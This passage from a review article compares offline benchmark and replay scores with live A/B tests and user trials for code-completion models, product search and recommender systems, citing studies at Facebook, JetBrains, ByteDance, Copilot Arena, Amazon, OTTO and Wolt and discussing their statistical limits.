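| Transformer, snapshots | 32.3% | 19.3% | 18.2 | +0.7% (p = 0.816) |
| n-gram, committed code | 18.3% | 8.1% | 17.3 | baseline |
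| n-gram, logged completions | 14.4% | 14.4% | 18.3 | +5.7% (p = 0.094) |
| n-gram, snapshots | 15.7% | 8.5% | 17.3 | +0.3% (p = 0.931) |

On the usual artificial test, which uses committed code, the Transformer trained on committed code scored 14 points higher than the one trained on logged completions. In live use, however, programmers accepted more suggestions from the model trained on logged completions. The n-gram models showed the same reversal. In both cases, an offline test that replayed logged requests correctly predicted which model would do better live.

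This is the clearest published case of an artificial test leading to the wrong choice of completion model, but the competing models differed only in their training data, and each did best on test items that resembled that data. When trained on the same data, the Transformer scored far higher than the n-gram model on both offline tests. Artificial tests seem most likely to mislead a team when it is deciding what to train on.

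The logged completions were also more recent than most of the committed code, since programmers had modified only 23% of the repository's files in the 90 days of logging. Aye and colleagues tested whether this explained the result by training a Transformer only on recently edited files. It scored 20.6% on the replay, hardly better than the original 20.3%. The kind of completion programmers ask for seems to matter more than how recent the code is. For example, the names they accepted were 12% longer on average than the identifiers in committed code.

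The live evidence is weaker than the offline evidence. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 12% for the Transformer's 6.2% gain. That interval is too narrow, because the calculation counts each programmer's day as a separate observation, although many people contributed several days. The researchers also ran each test until a difference reached 90% confidence, and stopping a test this way finds a difference between identical models more often than the stated error rate implies.

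They go too far in treating the high p-values as proof that snapshots and committed code were equally good in use. The same calculation gives an interval of about −5% to +7% for the snapshot Transformer, so the test could not rule out a gain as large as the one from logged completions.

### From offline gains to live gains

Accuracy in the Facebook study rose from 20.3% to 33.1%, a gain of 12.8 percentage points that is often given as 12.8%. In relative terms, the model made 63% more correct first guesses, and programmers accepted 6.2% more suggestions.

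The difference arose partly because programmers write a limited number of names in a day and already completed many of them with the old menu. The new model could add completions only when its better ordering changed what the programmer did.

In follow-up work at Facebook, Zhou and colleagues ran three more A/B tests on Hack programmers to find out whether a model benefits from training on general code as well as logged completions. Pretraining means first training a model on plentiful general code, and fine-tuning means continuing with examples of the actual task, here logged completions. The offline scores in the table come from a replay.

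| Change to the model | Correct first guess, before and after | Relative gain offline | Gain in accepted suggestions, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on logged completions | 39.73% → 41.91% | 5.5% | 3.86% |
| Pretraining on snapshots | 36.32% → 41.91% | 15.4% | 6.63% |
| Pretraining on committed code | 36.32% → 39.61% | 9.1% | 3.62% |

All three changes helped both offline and live, so the replay predicted the right direction each time. The relative gains offline were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as the live gains. Fine-tuning and pretraining on committed code rank in opposite orders offline and live, but their live results are so close that the reversal is probably noise.

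Gains in accuracy don't translate into accepted suggestions at a fixed rate. In the earlier study, 12.8 points of accuracy brought 6.2% more accepted suggestions, while in the follow-up 5.6 points brought 6.63%. Committed code made a poor test in the earlier study, but it was still helpful for training, provided that the model then learned from real completions.

At JetBrains, Bibaev and colleagues compared their new ranking model with the editor's hand-written rules, first in a replay and then in an A/B test. They scored the replay in two ways. One score counted every list shown during a request, including those the editor updated as the programmer typed. The other counted only the list shown at the start, when a good suggestion saves the most typing.

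| Measure | Old rules | New model | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: correct name first, all lists | 0.761 | 0.870 | +14% | |
| Replay: correct name first, initial lists | 0.634 | 0.799 | +26% | |
| Replay: correct name in first five, all lists | 0.957 | 0.981 | +3% | |
| Live: characters typed per request | 2.073 | 1.832 | −12% | 0.008 |
| Live: letters typed before selecting a name | 2.628 | 2.275 | −13% | < 0.001 |
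| Live: requests that ended with a selection | 0.247 | 0.292 | +18% | 0.018 |
| Live: programmer typed out a listed name | 0.416 | 0.346 | −17% | < 0.001 |
| Live: programmer opened the list by shortcut | 0.047 | 0.079 | +68% | < 0.001 |

The new model did better in both evaluations, and most of the relative changes were of similar size. The improvement looks different when the same results are expressed in other ways. The model nearly halved the share of lists with the wrong name at the top, from 23.9% to 13.0%. In the live test, it saved about one keystroke for every four requests.

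The log shows that much of the offline improvement made no difference because programmers often typed out names instead of selecting them from the list. In the live test, 63.8% of requests under the new model ended with the programmer either selecting a name from the list or typing one that was on it, and in more than half of these the programmer typed it. Some of the typed names are probably keywords such as `for`, which people can type faster than they can select. In the replay, the correct name came first in 87% of lists, but the replay gives full credit whether or not anyone looks at the menu.

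The increase in selections is the result closest to what the tool is for, but Bibaev's team does not count it as significant because its p-value was 0.018 and they required one below 0.01. At Facebook, 0.094 had been low enough for the n-gram models. The JetBrains team had good reason to be strict, since they calculated several dozen live metrics and a few would probably look significant by chance under a looser threshold. Still, 0.018 is weak evidence of a gain, and missing the threshold does not show that there was none.

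The model improved replay scores most for general functions such as `abs()` and least for calls to library interfaces. Library calls remained the weakest part of completion at JetBrains. Hellendoorn and colleagues had found that programmers spend a large share of their completion time on method calls.

JetBrains' results support the use of replays, but they cannot show whether a test made from finished code would have worked as well, because JetBrains did not score its two rankers on an artificial benchmark.

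### A benchmark that moved with acceptance

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) include a small comparison of this kind with *RepoMasterEval*, a benchmark they built by cutting 288 pieces of code from six open-source projects in Python and TypeScript. A model must fill each gap using the code before and after it and related snippets from the rest of the project. Its answer counts as correct if the project's tests pass.

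Existing tests often miss errors, so the researchers introduced faults into the original code, such as a wrong operator, to see whether the tests caught them. When the tests missed a fault, the researchers added more. Nobody requested the 288 completions, so the items are still synthetic, but they resemble a programmer's situation more closely than a written exercise does.

The researchers, most of whom work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, then followed an in-house completion model for a month as its developers released new versions. They compared its pass rate on RepoMasterEval, its live acceptance rate, and its score on HumanEval, a popular benchmark in which a model writes a short Python function from a description. To protect company secrets, they published only the changes in these figures.

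| Version | HumanEval | Python: benchmark | Python: acceptance | TypeScript: benchmark | TypeScript: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +0.8% | −0.9% | −0.1% | +5.2% | +1.2% |
| 1.2 | −8.9% | +6.3% | +1.4% | +5.2% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 | −14.8% | +5.1% | +1.2% | +8.1% | +3.9% |

Wu and colleagues describe these as changes from the previous version, but the steps between versions that they quote in their discussion fit only if every row shows the change from version 1.0. On that reading, RepoMasterEval and live acceptance rank the four versions in the same order for Python, so they agree in direction on all six pairs. For TypeScript they agree on five pairs, and the sixth is a tie on the benchmark. HumanEval agrees with acceptance on only one pair in six for each language. If the rows do show changes from the previous version, RepoMasterEval still matches acceptance on every pair.

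Version 1.1 scored higher on HumanEval than versions 1.2 and 1.3, but users liked it less. This is probably because versions 1.2 and 1.3 had extra training on the company's own code, which helped with real projects but hurt on textbook exercises.

Four versions are still very little evidence. A random ordering would match their ranking by Python acceptance rate one time in 24. The versions are also not independent, since most of HumanEval's disagreement comes from one decision, the extra training on company code. If the changes are in percentage points, version 1.1's 0.9 fall in Python score is about one of the 115 Python tasks, and the corresponding fall in acceptance is a tenth of a point.

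The live figures come from successive versions over a month, and Wu and colleagues do not describe assigning users to versions at random. Acceptance rates can change for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, Ziegler and colleagues found that American users of GitHub's Copilot had an average acceptance rate of 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. That difference is larger than most of the changes in the table.

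The same paper has stronger evidence that the two benchmarks measure different abilities, though only from offline scores. The version of the open model DeepSeek-Coder trained to follow instructions scored 75.6% on HumanEval, against 47.6% for the basic version. On the Python part of RepoMasterEval, the basic version led with 40.9% against 33.0%. In one example, the instruction-following model filled the gap and then kept writing unneeded functions. GPT-4 fell from 82.3% to 22.6%, often because it repeated the code before the gap or added explanations. A programmer would notice these faults immediately, but exercises that ask for a complete function don't test whether a model stops at the end of a gap.

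### Choosing between two suggestions

Each of the live comparisons above covers a few versions from one company. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from several developers on the same users. Its free VS Code extension shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to insert the upper suggestion, presses Shift+Tab to insert the lower one, or keeps typing to ignore both. Each insertion counts as a vote for the model that produced the suggestion.

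In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes. The extension put the two suggestions in random order and displayed them only when both were ready, so that users would not favour the faster model. From the votes, the researchers estimated a strength β for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(model i beats model j) = e^βi / (e^βi + e^βj)

Two models of equal strength each win half of their contests. If one is stronger by 0.4, it wins about 60%.

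The models fall into three tiers. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest, closely followed by Codestral. Five models of similar strength formed the middle tier, and users liked two models least. The table compares this ranking with others using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.

| Ranking compared with programmers' votes | Rank correlation |
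|---|---|
| Three fixed coding benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench) | between −0.15 and 0.10 |
| Chatbot Arena, all conversations | 0.48 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding conversations only | 0.62 |

The fixed benchmarks had almost no relation to what programmers chose in the editor. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions, had a moderate relation to those choices. Small models such as GPT-4o mini tended to do better on the fixed benchmarks than with programmers.

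Chi and colleagues attribute this to the difference in tasks. Their users worked in 103 programming languages, and only 18% of the requests involved designing algorithms, a main focus of many benchmarks. When the researchers compared algorithm design with website and server code, 31% of the win rates between pairs of models shifted substantially. Only 7% did when they compared Python with other languages.

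This is plausible, but the numbers are noisy. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even the 0.62 is not significant. Five of the ten models are nearly tied in the votes, so their order is partly luck, which lowers the correlation with any other ranking. The results for separate kinds of task are even less reliable, because the votes average about 260 per pair of models, with fewer than 50 per pair for algorithm design.

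Other features of the experiment affect what the votes mean:

- Fewer than 1% of the suggestions served led to a vote. A model gets no penalty for making a suggestion when none was wanted, since programmers then ignore both.
- The median programmer took seven seconds to choose, which is enough to read a suggestion but seldom enough to test it. The fixed benchmarks run the code.
- Waiting for both suggestions removes the advantage of a fast model, although Chi and colleagues found that users accept fewer suggestions when they have to wait longer.
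- Models built for chat could hardly fill gaps in code until the researchers changed the instructions. On an offline test the change raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B from 7.4% to 49%. The votes therefore judge a model together with its instructions.

A low correlation between the votes and a benchmark shows that a team can't use one to predict the other, but it does not by itself make the benchmark wrong, since the two measure different things. The three fixed benchmarks were close to useless for predicting which suggestions programmers would take from these ten models, all of which were strong coders at the time. Including weaker models would probably have made the agreement look stronger, as it does in search evaluation.

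### What companies report about their own products

Companies that sell completion tools have far more users than these researchers, and they publish some of their live results. In 2025 GitHub reported that a new custom model for Copilot's completions had raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The new model also produces text three times as fast. Waiting strongly affects acceptance in Copilot Arena, so some of the gain may come from speed rather than better suggestions. The size of a live gain also depends on the metric, as it does in offline tests.

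Live results for tools that predict the programmer's next edit need more careful reading. GitHub's A/B tests for three releases in 2025 compared each new model with the one then in use. The editor company Cursor published similar figures for its Tab model in a September 2025 post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). Multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate gives a rough estimate of the change in accepted suggestions.

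| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next-edit model, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| Copilot next-edit model, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| Copilot next-edit model, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | about +1% |

In three of the four releases, users saw about a fifth to a quarter fewer suggestions but accepted about as many as before. The benefit was fewer interruptions, which the acceptance rate reflects only indirectly. Replaying accepted suggestions would not have detected this benefit at all, because a log of them has no entries for moments when it was best to suggest nothing.

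Cursor also trains its model on users' live reactions to its suggestions. Old logs contain reactions only to suggestions that users saw, so Cursor has to release each new version to users. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours.

Using live users' reactions for both training and testing avoids most of the differences between offline tests and real use, but it makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret, because a higher rate is partly an inevitable result of the training. Finding out whether programmers finish their work faster requires a different measurement.

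## Live tests of search and recommendation rankers

The live tests of code completion each compared too few models to estimate how often an offline score picks the right one, but large shopping sites test many more rankers on their users. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) checked how often each of 36 offline metrics picked the same winner as Amazon's live tests of 114 pairs of product-search rankers. The best metrics did so in 97% of the pairs with a statistically significant live difference. Studies of recommenders have often found weaker agreement, and on one news site the best method offline was the worst live.

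### Purchases at Amazon

Amazon compared the rankers by interleaving over billions of searches. The live measure was purchased units, the number of products customers bought. The two rankers differed significantly in 101 of the 114 pairs.

For the offline scores, the researchers replayed about two million real queries shortly after customers had typed them. They labelled each product for a query in one of three ways:

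- whether a customer bought it
- how many units the customer bought
- the estimated probability of a purchase, meaning purchases divided by showings, with a correction for the product's position in the list

They then calculated NDCG and a simpler metric, the average label of the first 10 or 20 products regardless of order. The table shows directional agreement for the first 10 products, with ranges covering variants of the same metric.

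| Offline metric | Label | All 114 pairs | 101 pairs with a significant live difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | Bought or not | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| NDCG | Units bought | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Average label | Units bought | 92.1–93.0% | 97.0% |
| NDCG | Purchase probability | 72.8–75.4% | 77.2–78.2% |
| Average label | Purchase probability | 71.1–72.8% | 74.3–77.2% |

An agreement of 97% means the metric disagreed with the live result on three of the 101 pairs. The percentages also imply that NDCG with purchase labels matched the live result on 9 of the other 13 pairs, not much better than guessing. No metric could do very well on those 13, because chance may have decided the live winner.

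Several features of this setting help offline metrics predict live results. The offline label and the live measure both count purchases, so a ranker that moves bought products up the list does almost exactly what the live test rewards. The queries were recent, so the products on sale and the demand for them had hardly changed. Exposure probably matters less in product search than in recommendation, since customers type in what they want. With two million queries, chance has little effect on the offline scores.

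The poor results for purchase probability are surprising because this label corrects for exposure. They may come from the noise that such corrections add for rarely shown products. A product that sold once in two showings gets a probability of 50%, while one that sold 300 times in 10,000 showings gets 3%. A ranker that puts the first product on top will score well offline but may sell little. Rounding the probabilities to a few levels, which reduces noise, raised the agreement of the average-label metric by as much as seven points. Even so, the probability metrics' agreement on the 101 pairs was only 66% to 78% across all versions.

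These metrics were also the most sensitive. In offline comparisons of all 6,328 possible pairs of the 113 rankers, NDCG with probability labels found a significant difference in over 99%, slightly more than NDCG with purchase labels. Yet NDCG with probability labels picked the wrong live winner in more than a fifth of the 101 pairs. A statistically significant offline gain therefore doesn't guarantee a live one, because a large test set reduces random error but leaves any error in the labels.

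The 97% figure comes from only 101 pairs, so the true rate could be as low as about 92%. Wang and colleagues also do not report how often the existing ranker beat its challenger. If it usually won, a rule that always chose the existing ranker would also have scored well, and position and exposure effects would make logged purchases favour that ranker too.

### The most popular stories on a news site

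Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, found that recommending the most popular stories on a Swiss news site was the best strategy offline but the worst live. In the live test, recommenders that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that readers clicked, by up to 35%, and visits became 2.5 times as long.

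Popular stories have an advantage in a replay partly because the site has shown them more often. A recommender can also score well in a replay by predicting what readers would have found without help. Suppose 60 out of 100 readers open the lead story from the front page. A recommender that always suggests the lead story gets 60 correct predictions offline. On the live site, those 60 readers have already read the story or will see it anyway, so a link to it beside another article gains few clicks.

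Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023) report in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* that random recommendations did much better live than offline. By their summary, the Swiss team credited exploration, because readers clicked on stories they would not otherwise have found.

If accuracy alone is a poor guide, a combination of metrics might do better. Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, combined accuracy with three other properties:

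- diversity, or how much the recommended stories differ from one another
- coverage, or how much of the catalogue the recommender uses
- serendipity, or whether it suggests stories that are useful but unexpected

They proposed using the resulting model to tune recommenders without live tests. Kasalický and colleagues note that the work did not produce a universal formula for live performance.

### Twelve recommenders at a travel agency

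Peska and Vojtas (2018), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, tried a wider range of metrics at a medium-sized Czech travel agency. They built 800 recommenders from three methods, which matched tours by attributes such as destination and price, by written description, or by whether people tended to view them in the same session. The variants also differed in how they used a customer's browsing history and in whether they promoted new or varied tours.

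The offline test used 3,400 page visits by 970 customers, all from the last month and a half of a two-and-a-half-year log. The researchers calculated 18 metrics, which often disagreed. On a reduced set of seven metrics, 547 of the 800 variants were on the Pareto front, meaning that no other variant was at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A team would have had to decide which metric to trust before it could reject most of the variants.

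For the live test, the researchers chose 12 variants with the best or worst scores on the metrics and divided the site's users among these variants for a month. The table shows five of the 12. The live figures are for customers who had looked at one to five tours before.

| Method | Variant number | MRR offline | Recommended tours that were new to the customer | Click-through rate, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
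| Similar attributes | 7 | 0.15 | 80% | 1.12% |
| Visited in the same session | 10 | 0.14 | 78% | 0.95% |
| Similar descriptions | 3 | 0.03 | 82% | 0.89% |
| Similar attributes | 8 | 0.13 | 80% | 0.73% |
| Similar attributes | 6 | 0.14 | 96% | 0.56% |

Variants 7 and 6 had nearly the same MRR, but customers clicked on variant 7's recommendations twice as often. Peska and Vojtas suspect that variant 6 did badly because it avoided tours the customer had already looked at. People choosing a holiday may well want to return to a tour they are considering, and earlier research had found that reminders attract more clicks than other recommendations. The two variants also weighted the customer's history differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reminders. Variant 3 had a fifth of variant 7's MRR but came fourth out of 12 in the live test.

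In the published figures for all 12 variants, the variant with the higher MRR also had the higher click-through rate in 36 (about 63%) of the 57 pairs that were not tied on either measure. Guessing would give 50%.

Part of the disagreement must be noise in the live test. The 12 variants received 928 clicks from 4,287 users, or about 77 clicks per variant, so the chance error in each click-through rate is at least 11% of the rate. Two variants would have to differ by roughly 30% to be reliably distinguished in the test, and many pairs were closer than that. Customers usually had to scroll down to see the recommendations, which kept clicks low. They later visited a recommended tour 2,102 times, more than twice as often as they clicked on a recommendation.

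The relation between offline and live results also changed with the number of tours a customer had seen. Among people who had seen no more than five, variants with better ranking scores, such as MRR and NDCG, tended to get more clicks. The relation weakened for people who had seen 6 to 15 tours and became negative for those who had seen 16 or more. Novelty, by contrast, mattered more to experienced customers. Peska and Vojtas suggest that these customers had already seen the obvious choices, because the agency had a fairly small catalogue and its site was easy to browse. A metric averaged over all customers would hide this reversal and depend mostly on newcomers, who were the most active group on the site.

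The researchers then trained a simple regression model to predict the live results from the offline metrics and the length of the customer's history. Its ranking of the variants had a Kendall's τ of about 0.4 with the live ranking, which means the two agreed on the order of roughly 70% of pairs. They used the model to choose new recommenders from the original 800 and ran a second live test against variant 7, the best known recommender. The new choices had a click-through rate of 0.69% against 0.64% for variant 7, but the difference was not statistically significant and the test was too small to show an improvement.

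Offline results have matched live results more closely in at least one other recommendation task. In the 2017 RecSys Challenge, a competition to recommend jobs, teams first developed their systems on stored data, and the organisers then invited some of them to make live recommendations. Peska and Vojtas report that most of these teams performed about as well live as they had offline.

### Penalising popularity and respecting time

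Offline tests tend to overrate popular items, so an evaluator can try giving less credit for them. Kasalický and colleagues tested this on five live services: an alcohol shop, a pet shop, a fashion shop, a supplier of African goods and a video-streaming site. They ran five versions of the same type of recommender on each service for 18 days, and each user always saw the same version. The number of users per version ranged from about 6,300 at the fashion shop to 68,800 at the pet shop. A recommendation counted as successful if the user opened at least one of the suggested items within ten minutes.

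Their starting point was ordinary Recall@k with "leave-one-out" testing. The evaluator hides one item from a user's history, gives the recommender the rest, including any later items, and checks whether it suggests the hidden one. If a pet owner bought puppy food and, a year later, adult dog food, the test can use the second purchase to predict the first, which no live recommender could do.

The researchers changed this test in two ways. To respect time, they gave the recommender only what the user had done before the hidden event. To penalise popularity, they multiplied the credit for each correct suggestion by

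(item's popularity)^(−β)

If β is 0, all items count equally. At β = 0.3, a correct suggestion of an item 100 times as popular as another gets about a quarter as much credit as a correct suggestion of the less popular item, because 100^(−0.3) ≈ 0.25.

They then measured how often the version with the best offline score was also the best of the five in live use.

| Way of choosing among five versions | Picked the live winner |
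|---|---|
| Ordinary Recall@k | 12.86% |
| Random guess | 20% |
| Recall@k with time order and β = 0.3 | 34.29% |

Ordinary recall did worse than a random guess. The improved metric did better but still picked the wrong version about two times out of three. Stronger penalties on popular items did not always help, so popularity is not simply an error to remove and sometimes reflects what many people like.

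The precise percentages make the evidence for the improvement look stronger than it is. They correspond to 9 and 24 correct choices out of 70, which fits five services and the 14 list lengths, from 1 to 50 items, for which the researchers calculated recall. The 14 results for one service are closely related because they come from the same five versions and the same live winner. Going from always wrong to always right on a single service would add 14 correct choices, almost the whole improvement. The researchers also chose β = 0.3 and the time-ordered test as the best of 42 combinations after seeing the live results. They did not test that choice on another service, so 34% is probably too high a forecast for a new one.

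Picking the best of five is harder than picking the better of two, so the 34% isn't directly comparable to Amazon's 97%. The five versions also differed only in settings, such as the size of the internal representation, and may have been close in quality.

### One model for five test groups at OTTO

To learn which offline metric to trust, a company needs live results for several models with different offline scores. Training and running them all at once is expensive. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which the paper's authors tried at the German online shop OTTO.

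They trained one neural network to predict both which product a shopper would click next and whether the shopper would order it. During training, the network received randomly varied weights for the two tasks as part of its input and learned to adjust its recommendations to them. The researchers could then shift the recommendations towards clicks or orders by changing the weights, without retraining. They calculated the offline metrics at five settings and gave each setting to a random fifth of OTTO's users for two weeks in 2024. Each group produced about 5.3 million impressions (showings of recommendations).

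The offline metric for clicks was Recall@20. For orders, the researchers defined a new metric, order density, the share of clicked items in the top 20 that the shopper then ordered. They also multiplied the two metrics.

| Offline metric that rises by 1% | Live measure | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click-through rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
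| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

Recall@20 predicted clicks well, but settings with higher recall led to fewer orders per click. In this experiment the extra clicks more than made up for that drop, so the settings with higher recall sold more. A team that looked only at orders per click would therefore have chosen the wrong setting.

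The narrow intervals reflect 26.5 million impressions, but there were only five values of each offline metric, all produced by changing the balance between clicks and orders in one model. Any other metric that changed steadily with that balance would also have appeared to predict clicks or sales. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to set the balance in this model, but weaker evidence that Recall@20 would pick the better of two differently built models, which is the choice in most live tests.

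A model with only one task has no such balance to vary, so Wilm and Normann propose adding a second task that pushes the model to recommend every item with equal probability. Shifting the balance toward this task gradually makes the recommendations worse. They did not report a live test of this version. Such a test would show whether a metric can detect deliberate damage, which is probably easier to detect than the small improvements that teams usually look for.

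### A delivery app where offline gains carried over

Wolt, a delivery company owned by DoorDash, ranks restaurants and shops for users in over 30 countries. In *Balancing Trial and Reorder*, Kurovski, Nagy and colleagues (2026) describe three successive versions of a new ranker and the A/B test of each. They wanted users to try more new stores without making it harder to reorder from familiar ones, so they calculated MRR separately for first orders from a store and for repeat orders.

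Version 1 replaced the older rankers for restaurants, and version 2 put more weight on first orders. The offline ranges in the table cover six large countries. The ranges for version 2 are calculated from the two versions' published gains over the older rankers. The A/B tests ran for two weeks in the ten largest countries.

| | Version 1 against the old rankers | Version 2 against version 1 |
|---|---|---|
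| Offline MRR, first orders | +7.5% to +19.8% | about +4% to +9% |
| Live rate of first orders | +5.5% | +0.45% |
| Offline MRR, repeat orders | −11.4% to +11.2% | about −18% to −3% |
| Live conversion rate, all orders | +0.16% (p = 0.017) | −0.05% (p = 0.398) |

Both versions showed gains on first orders offline and live, and both live gains were statistically significant, but the offline gains were not a reliable guide to the size of the live ones. Version 1's offline gain was between 1.4 and 3.6 times its live gain, while version 2's was about 9 to 20 times its live gain. A team that used the ratio from the first test to predict version 2's live gain would have expected a much larger gain than it had.

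Part of the offline gain over the old rankers may come from an uneven comparison. The old order included advertisements and other adjustments made after ranking, which pushed some good stores down, while the new ranker's offline order did not. Kurovski and colleagues expect that a direct comparison of the models would narrow the gap. The offline results also varied between training runs by 10% to 30% of the average gain, so the figures for single countries are only a rough guide.

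Offline, version 2 ranked repeat orders worse than version 1 did in all six countries, but the live conversion rate hardly changed. People who want their usual restaurant probably scroll or search until they find it, much as programmers type out a name that is too far down the list. A lower position would then delay them by a few seconds and leave the conversion rate unchanged, though it would reduce MRR sharply. However, the conversion rate combines first and repeat orders, so a gain in first orders may hide a small loss in repeat orders. Kurovski and colleagues don't report a live measure for repeat orders alone.

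The offline tests still helped the team balance first orders against repeat orders. The team retrained the ranker 150 times with different settings and plotted the results for the two kinds of order against each other. Giving first orders 1.5 times the weight of repeat orders led to strong gains on repeat orders and a small loss on first orders, while a weight of 3 had roughly the opposite effect. For each country, the team then chose the setting with the largest gain on first orders that kept the loss on repeat orders within 15%. No setting met this limit in Germany. The larger offline losses had no visible effect on conversion, so the limit may be stricter than necessary, but only live tests of several settings could establish that.

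Version 3 used one model for both restaurants and shops. In a three-week test in all of Wolt's countries, it raised the rate of first orders from shops by 1.31%, again with no significant change in overall conversion. It also reduced advertising revenue by 0.43%. The advertising system still used a variant of the old ranker, and the team believes revenue fell because that variant had not kept up with the improved store ranking. Measuring how well the ranker places stores that people order from would not reveal such an effect on another part of the business.

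### When the live system differs from the tested model

An offline gain can also disappear because the model doesn't get the same information in live use as it did in the offline test. A ranker scores each item from a set of features, such as the user's past orders or the distance to a restaurant. An offline program can assemble these from complete records without a tight time limit, but a live server has to fetch them while the user waits. At Wolt, 99% of requests finish within about 60 milliseconds, including fetching the features and running the model.

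If a feature is missing or out of date when the server looks it up, the model scores the item as if the user or the store were different. Many rankers also represent users and items as embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meanings change each time a team retrains the model. If the server combines a user's embedding from one version with a store's embedding from another, the result is close to meaningless, although nothing appears to be missing. Offline tests can't reveal either fault because they never use the live server's data.

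Kurovski and colleagues use the same daily job to train the model and to write users' order histories to the database that the live server reads, so that training and live use rely on the same version. The order histories can be up to a day old in live use, which the team accepts because people order fairly seldom. Other features reach that database at intervals of a few hours to a day.

New stores are also a problem because part of the ranker can score only stores that were in its training data. The team saw no clear decline in quality during the first 28 days after training, but it retrains the model daily because the number of unknown stores would otherwise grow quickly. An offline test on old data would miss this problem if it left out stores that had opened since.

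An offline test can also give a ranker information that it would lack in live use. Wolt's ranker has two stages, and the output of the first is a feature for the second. If the first stage trained on the orders used to test the ranker, its output would contain the answers, so the team ends the first stage's training data two days earlier. The offline test also ranks every store available to the user, because the live ranker has no advance information about which ones the user will see.

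A team can check for such differences by recording the features and scores from the live server, then recalculating the scores for the same requests with its offline program. If the scores differ, the team should repair the system before blaming the offline metric.

### Conditions for agreement

The search and recommendation studies differ in their users, metrics and amount of live data all at once.

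| Work | What the offline test rewards | What the live test counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Placing bought products high | Units bought | Same winner in up to 97% of pairs with a significant difference |
| Garcin and colleagues | Predicting what people read | Clicks on recommendations | Best method offline came last live |
| Peska and Vojtas | Predicting which tours people visit | Clicks on recommendations | Same winner in about 63% of pairs |
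| Kasalický and colleagues | Predicting which items people open | Recommended items opened within ten minutes | Best of five versions found 13% to 34% of the time |
| Wilm and Normann | Predicting clicks and orders | Clicks, orders per click and units sold | Matching measures rose together |
| Kurovski and colleagues | Placing the chosen store high | First orders and overall conversion | Right direction for first orders, losses on repeat orders not visible live |

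Comparisons within a single study give the clearest evidence of why offline and live results disagree. At Amazon, changing only the metric and its labels, with the same rankers, queries and live results, reduced agreement from 97% to between 66% and 78%. Choosing a label that measures the same outcome as the live test can therefore matter more than choosing between NDCG and a simpler formula. OTTO's results fit this, since recall on clicks predicted live clicks but moved in the opposite direction to orders per click.

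A shared label is not enough when people would have found the item anyway. Someone searching for a product needs the ranker to find it among many others, so placing the purchased product higher saves effort and may decide the sale, whereas a news site's reader has already seen the headlines. Avoiding familiar items does not always help, however. At the travel agency, the variant that avoided tours people had already seen received the fewest clicks, and customers' experience alone was enough to reverse the relation between ranking scores and clicks.

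Weak agreement between offline and live results can also come from noise in the live test. Amazon's winners were based on billions of searches, while the travel agency's were based on about 77 clicks per variant. Chance probably decided some of the agency's winners, so the 63% agreement understates how well MRR worked there, but it would take a larger test to measure by how much.

Agreement should also be lower between models of similar quality, as it was for the 13 Amazon pairs without a significant live difference. Wang and colleagues do not publish the sizes of the live differences, and with billions of searches even a tiny difference can be significant. It is unclear whether their 97% agreement applies to the small improvements that a team with a mature ranker usually has to judge, or mainly to pairs in which one ranker was much better.

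## Benchmark scores compared with trials on people

Logs and live tests record what users did, but seldom whether they were right to do it. A programmer who accepts a faulty completion raises the acceptance rate as much as one who accepts a correct completion. In a trial, researchers recruit people and give them tasks with known right answers, so they can check whether each person succeeded. They can also include a control group that works without the tool. Companies rarely do this in A/B tests, which usually compare a new version with the previous one.

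Recruited people do not have their own reasons for doing the task, however. They may persist longer than they would at home because someone is paying them, or take less care because nothing depends on the result. Trials are also small. Suppose 100 people use one model, 100 use another, and about half of each group succeed. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07

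A gap of less than about 14 percentage points would therefore not be statistically significant.

### Searching with a better engine

In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, an early trial on search engines, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) first used offline tests to find the word-weighting formula that most improved an engine's score. They then gave the old and new versions to 24 people, who had six tasks, each to find as many different answers to a question as they could. The new version scored 0.32 on mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant documents high in the list, and the old version scored 0.27. Searchers did not save significantly more relevant documents with the new version.

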